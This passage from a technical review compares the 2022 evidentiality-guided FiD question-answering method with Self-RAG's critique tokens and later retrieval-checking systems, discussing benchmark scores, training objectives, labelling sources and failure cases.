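No one appears to have published an independent replication of the whole method. Readers can check the reported scores with the released models, but retraining takes more care because the example training command in Ecosyste.ms' copy of the code's documentation uses two passages per question and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, whereas the paper gives 20 passages and $10^{-5}$. Some researchers have reused the labelling idea. For example, *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA* (2023) applies a similar procedure to a mix of retrieved passages and passages written by a language model.

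*RFiD* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2023) is the closest outside test. It also trained FiD's encoder to classify passages while the decoder learned to answer, but it used string matching for the labels and a simple classifier instead of a second decoder. It then gave the classifier's prediction to the answer decoder by appending one of two learned vectors to each passage's encoding.

They report that their base-size model beat that of Asai and colleagues by 50.7 to 49.8 on Natural Questions and by 69.6 to 67.8 on TriviaQA. The comparison is unfair because their model read 100 passages per question instead of 20. Their own plain FiD, also with 100 passages, beat the 2022 model too, scoring 50.2 and 69.0. Their method improved on that baseline by 0.5 and 0.6 points.

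Wang, Yu and Zhang's ablation is more informative. With T5-large, they trained a version that classifies passages but doesn't pass the classifications to the decoder, much like the 2022 design. It raised FiD's score from 52.8 to 53.4 on Natural Questions and from 71.9 to 72.2 on TriviaQA. The 0.6-point gain on Natural Questions is close to the 0.4 points that Asai and colleagues got from string-matched labels. Passing the classifications to the decoder raised the scores further, to 54.3 and 72.6. On Natural Questions, the decoder's average attention to a passage with the answer string was 3.82 times its attention to one without it in FiD, 4.02 times with classification alone and 4.41 times when the decoder also received the classifications. They used a single seed, so the smaller differences are uncertain here too, but the results suggest that joint training helps a little by itself and that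 the 2022 model lost some accuracy by not passing its classifications to the answer decoder.

Evidence labels may not be necessary for gains of this size. Zhang and colleagues continued training FiD while hiding two of the four highest-ranked passages, using an algorithm that learned which two to hide. This stopped the model from depending on the highest-ranked passages and required no evidence labels. With base-size models and 100 passages, the score rose from 50.1 to 51.3 on Natural Questions and from 69.3 to 69.9 on TriviaQA. Asai and colleagues obtained nearly the same gains by teaching the model to recognize evidence.

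## How the method compares with Self-RAG's critique tokens

The 2022 model learns to judge evidence during training but does not use its judgements when it answers. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model that writes such judgements into its own output and uses them to choose between possible answers.

Self-RAG builds on Meta's open model Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Asai, Wu and colleagues added special tokens to its vocabulary, called reflection tokens, which the model generates in between ordinary text. The Retrieve token controls when the model searches, and the other three types are critique tokens.

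| Token | Based on | Values | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | input and text so far | yes, no, continue | whether to fetch passages |
| ISREL | input and passage | relevant, irrelevant | whether the passage has useful information |
| ISSUP | input, passage and output | full, partial or no support | whether the passage supports the output |
| ISUSE | input and output | 1 to 5 | whether the output is a helpful response |

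### How Self-RAG chooses a sentence

Self-RAG writes one sentence at a time. Before each sentence, it computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the Retrieve token, and searches if the share of "yes" in their total exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.2 for most tasks, which made searches frequent.

After a search, Self-RAG takes each passage separately and generates ISREL, then a candidate sentence, then ISSUP and ISUSE for that candidate. With the default five passages, this gives five candidates. Self-RAG keeps the two that score highest, continues from both, and returns the best complete text.

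The score of a candidate $y_t$ written from passage $d$ is

$$f = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + 1.0\,s_{rel} + 1.0\,s_{sup} + 0.5\,s_{use}$$

where the first term is the probability the model gives the sentence itself, and the others come from the probabilities of the critique tokens:

$$s_{rel} = P(\text{relevant}) \qquad s_{sup} = P(\text{full}) + 0.5\,P(\text{partial})$$

$$s_{use} = P(5) + 0.5\,P(4) - 0.5\,P(2) - P(1)$$

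The weights 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 are defaults, and users can change them without retraining the model.

Suppose someone asks Self-RAG when the fictional Larkfield Bridge opened. Passage A gives the bridge's opening date as 1931, and passage B gives the Larkfield Tunnel's as 1938.

| | "It opened in 1931" (from A) | "It opened in 1938" (from B) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| $s_{rel}$ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
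| $s_{sup}$ | 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 |
| $s_{use}$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.50 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.375 = 2.625 | 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.375 = 1.975 |

The model gives the wrong sentence a higher probability, but the right one wins because its passage supports it. ISUSE doesn't help here, since it rates how helpful a response looks regardless of whether it is true. The critique scores can total from −0.5 to 2.5, while the sentence probability is at most 1, so the critique tokens usually matter more, which is a risk if they are wrong. If the model mistook the tunnel for the bridge and gave passage B 0.90 for relevance and 0.95 for support, the wrong date would win by 2.925 to 2.625.

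### The two designs part by part

| | 2022 method | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a passage without an answer | evidentiality predictor, in training | ISREL, while answering |
| Judging a passage with an answer | labelling model, for the correct answer | ISSUP, for the model's own sentence |
| Source of the labels | human annotation and leave-one-out generation | GPT-4, copied by a critic model |
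| Passages behind each piece of text | all 20 together | one per candidate sentence |
| Effect on the answer | through the shared encoder | ranking of the candidates |

The training objectives are more alike than the systems look. Self-RAG learns by ordinary next-token prediction on text that includes the reflection tokens. For a one-sentence answer $y$ written from one passage $d$, the log-probability of the answer and its critique tokens splits into three parts:

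$$\log p(r_{rel} \mid x, d) + \log p(y \mid x, d, r_{rel}) + \log p(r_{sup}, r_{use} \mid x, d, r_{rel}, y)$$

The first part of Self-RAG's loss trains the model to predict relevance correctly, as $\mathcal{L}_{class}$ did in the 2022 method, and the second trains it to generate the correct answer, as $\mathcal{L}_{gen}$ did. Self-RAG weights every token equally, so it has no $\lambda$ to balance the two. The third part has no equivalent in the 2022 generator, which does not evaluate an answer after generating it.

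The model also generates ISREL before the sentence in the same sequence, so it can condition on its own relevance judgement as it writes, which the 2022 answer decoder couldn't do.

But ISREL is trained on weaker labels, which depend only on the input and the passage, while Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi used labels from a model that was given the correct answer. ISREL could therefore mark the passage about Dorman Eaton as relevant, although it isn't evidence. Self-RAG relies on ISSUP to catch such cases.

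ISSUP is closest to the 2022 labelling model when training data is being prepared, because the critic then classifies whether a passage supports the dataset's own output. Once trained, Self-RAG has no correct output to compare against, so it assesses whether the passage supports the sentence it has just generated. It can therefore check support on new questions, but a passage containing an error can fully support a false sentence.

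One drawback of handling passages separately is that Self-RAG has more difficulty writing a sentence that needs two of them. Each candidate draws on one newly retrieved passage, although different sentences can use different passages. FiD's decoder can combine facts from several passages in one answer. Self-RAG also generates more text, with up to ten candidates per sentence when it extends two partial texts using five passages each.

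### From leave-one-out tests to GPT-4's judgements

The 2022 method used leave-one-out tests, whereas Asai, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for judgements directly. They collected about 47,000 judgements and trained a critic, another copy of Llama 2 7B, to predict them. Using the critic was less expensive than running GPT-4 over the whole training set, and it made the work easier to reproduce. The critic added reflection tokens to about 146,000 input-output pairs, on which they then trained the generator. About 29% of these pairs came from Natural Questions, FEVER and Wizard of Wikipedia, three of the five datasets in the 2022 paper.

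| Token | GPT-4's agreement with the authors | Critic's agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 95% | 93.8% |
| ISREL | 95% | 80.2% |
| ISSUP | 90% | 93.5% |
| ISUSE | 80% | 73.5% |

Asai, Wu and colleagues write that the critic agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most types of token, but their figures show this for only two of the four. If the critic's errors were independent of GPT-4's, the critic would match the authors on about 77% of relevance judgements and 84% of support judgements. These estimates are rough, because the authors checked only 20 of GPT-4's judgements for each type of token. For ISSUP, the support token, the 95% interval for GPT-4's agreement with the authors runs from about 70% to 97%.

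The 2022 labelling model did better in its own check, with 95% of its positive labels correct, but it chose between two labels instead of three, and the check used different data. Neither paper shows which source of labels trains a better generator.

The generator is also trained on fewer bad passages than its 2022 counterpart. For each sentence that needs retrieval, Asai, Wu and colleagues put one passage into the training text. They choose one that is relevant and at least partly supports the sentence if the search found one, and a random passage otherwise. The model is therefore never trained to reject a plausible-looking passage when another retrieved passage supports the sentence. The 2022 predictor is constantly trained to do this, with 20 labelled passages per question.

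### What Self-RAG gained

The largest improvement was in citations. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers, Asai, Wu and colleagues measured whether the cited passages supported the claims and how many of the accepted short answers appeared in the generated text.

| Model, all with retrieval | Citation precision | Citation recall | Short answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
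| Alpaca 7B | 5.5 | 7.2 | 30.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, same training pairs | 5.0 | 7.5 | 31.0 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 30.0 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 70.3 | 71.3 | 31.7 |
| ChatGPT | 65.1 | 76.6 | 40.7 |

Alpaca is Llama trained to follow instructions, and the second row shows a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Self-RAG's training pairs without passages or reflection tokens. Self-RAG's citations were far better than those of either model, but its answers were no more complete. Alpaca 13B with retrieval found 34.8% of the short answers, more than either version of Self-RAG. Asai, Wu and colleagues nonetheless describe Self-RAG as the best non-proprietary model on all tasks.

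Part of Self-RAG's citation gain comes from how the systems produce citations. Self-RAG writes each candidate from a known passage, so it can attach that passage automatically. The baselines were prompted to add citations themselves, which small models in 2023 did badly.

Self-RAG did improve accuracy on other tasks. The 7B version scored 54.9% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 48.7% for the Llama 2 model trained on the same pairs. On PubHealth, which contains health claims to verify, the scores were 72.4% and 64.3%.

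The Self-RAG and 2022 papers both use TriviaQA's 11,313 test questions, which allows a rough comparison. The 2022 model scored 67.8%, against 66.4% for Self-RAG 7B and 69.3% for Self-RAG 13B. The 2022 model was much smaller but had the advantage of training on TriviaQA, while Self-RAG had more lenient scoring, which accepted any output containing the answer. These scores don't show a large gain on short factual questions, so Self-RAG's main advance over the earlier model was its range of tasks and its citations.

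When Asai, Wu and colleagues removed Self-RAG's support token (ISSUP) from the ranking in a 7B model trained on 50,000 examples, accuracy changed little.

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA, short answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Without ISSUP in the ranking | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| Top passage only | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Trained without the critic | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |

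The ASQA sample had 150 questions, so a drop of 1.5 points equals about two questions and could easily be noise. These scores also measure correct answers, while ISSUP should affect citations most. In a separate test, Asai, Wu and colleagues found that giving ISSUP more weight improved citation precision but made the text less fluent.

Training without the critic hurt performance more, especially on ASQA. This resembles the gain from joint training in the 2022 paper, but the two results are not directly comparable because the version without the critic also always trained on the top retrieved passage, whether or not it was good.

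### When the model's own judgement is wrong

Asai, Wu and colleagues had annotators check 50 samples from PopQA and a biography-writing task, and reported that ISREL and ISSUP mostly matched the annotators' judgements. Their published examples show several ways the tokens can still mislead.

Asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a passage about *Lying*, a book by Sam Harris, and answered "Sam Harris". Its critique tokens marked the passage relevant and the answer fully supported. FiD made the same kind of mistake with *Queen Sugar*. A model that confuses two titles when it answers is likely to confuse them again when it checks the answer, because it uses the same weights for both.

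In another example, Self-RAG generated the statement that Constantine's adoption of Sunday as a day of rest made it the seventh day of the week, and marked the statement as fully supported. The printed passage mentions the day of rest but not the claim about the seventh day, which came from the wording of the question. Asai, Wu and colleagues present this output as a success.

Self-RAG can also leave claims without a support token. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, it marked the first sentence fully supported, then used the "continue" value to write two more sentences from the same passage without adding a support token to either. Those sentences claim that Bodrov was born in Moscow and that he is president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers, but neither claim is in the passage.

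Sometimes Self-RAG's critique tokens correctly flag an error but don't prevent it. Self-RAG generated a sentence saying that the businessman Rory Tapner had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010, and correctly marked it as contradicted by a passage saying that he stepped down in 2015. A flagged sentence can remain in the output because the ranking picks the best candidate, which may still be bad. Users can instead set a hard rule that discards unsupported sentences.

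A correct ISSUP token shows only that a passage agrees with a sentence. The model may have remembered the fact and found a matching passage, which is the problem Abbas and colleagues studied in 2026. But Self-RAG seems to rely on memory less than comparable models. Only 2% of its correct answers on PopQA and TriviaQA were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15% to 20% for the Alpaca and Llama 2 chat models.

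### Was the 2022 paper a precursor?

There is little written evidence that the 2022 paper led to Self-RAG, although the designs have enough in common to make it look like an early version. The Self-RAG preprint of October 2023 doesn't cite the 2022 paper. It cites three other papers on which Asai was first author, so a reluctance to cite her own work is unlikely to explain the omission. Asai, Wu and colleagues say they were inspired by the reward models used in reinforcement learning, which score a model's outputs, and by earlier research on control tokens, which steer what a model writes.

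Asai's 2024 research statement, *Frontiers of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, lists both evidentiality-guided generation and Self-RAG among methods that help language models use retrieved information more efficiently. The third member of this loose group is a 2020 paper on data augmentation for consistent question answering.

In her doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Scaling*, Asai (2025) cites the 2022 paper as "related work in this direction" just after introducing Self-RAG. The phrase also covers a 2024 paper on detecting hallucinations, which came out after the Self-RAG preprint, so it can't mean that the cited works led to Self-RAG. Her detailed account of Self-RAG doesn't cite the 2022 paper, and she lists that paper among publications that the dissertation mentions only briefly.

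The 2022 method can fairly be called a precursor to Self-RAG in the sense that it is earlier work by some of the same people on the same problem, and it trains a generator to judge passages in a similar way. It would be too strong to say that Self-RAG was developed from it. Self-RAG doesn't use FiD, leave-one-out generation or a second decoder, and the 2022 paper doesn't include Self-RAG's most distinctive feature, choosing among outputs by the model's own critique.

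### Later ways of checking support

Self-RAG puts searching, writing and checking into one model, but some later systems separate them again. Asai cites the example of CRAG (Yan et al., 2024), which uses a separate lightweight classifier to control retrieval. Like the 2022 labelling model, this classifier is a small specialised model that does the judging, but it works while the system is answering. A separate checker can be replaced without retraining the generator, and it need not share the generator's mistakes.

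Asai also notes that Self-RAG can't do much if every retrieved passage is irrelevant, and that its evaluation relied mainly on Wikipedia for knowledge. She says it also needs special training, because even strong models often failed to produce the required tokens reliably when she and her colleagues tried prompting them instead.

OpenScholar, a later system by Asai and colleagues for answering questions about scientific literature, gives feedback on its own drafts in ordinary language. It searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers, reorders the results and drafts an answer with citations. It then comments on the draft, for example by requesting more empirical findings on one point. It searches again if necessary, revises the answer and verifies the citations. Unlike a support score, a comment can identify what is missing. The method also works with a general model such as GPT-4o,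 without special tokens.

The developers used this process to create training data for their own 8-billion-parameter model, filtering the examples by factuality and organisation. Judgements about quality shape the training data, as they did in 2022, but here they also guide the revision of each answer. Asai reports that the 8B system outperformed GPT-4o and the research tools Perplexity Pro and PaperQA2 on a benchmark that she and her colleagues built. Experts preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by other experts more than half the time. OpenScholar also had its own paper collection and retrievers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the feedback.

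Asai suggests replacing Self-RAG's fixed training examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different searches and answers and learns from the results. *Lost in the Noise* uses a related idea, rewarding a model for picking out helpful information. Like the 2022 evidentiality loss, this reward is used during training, but it applies to reasoning the model writes before answering, so the model's judgement of what is helpful can influence the answer directly, as Self-RAG's ISREL token does.
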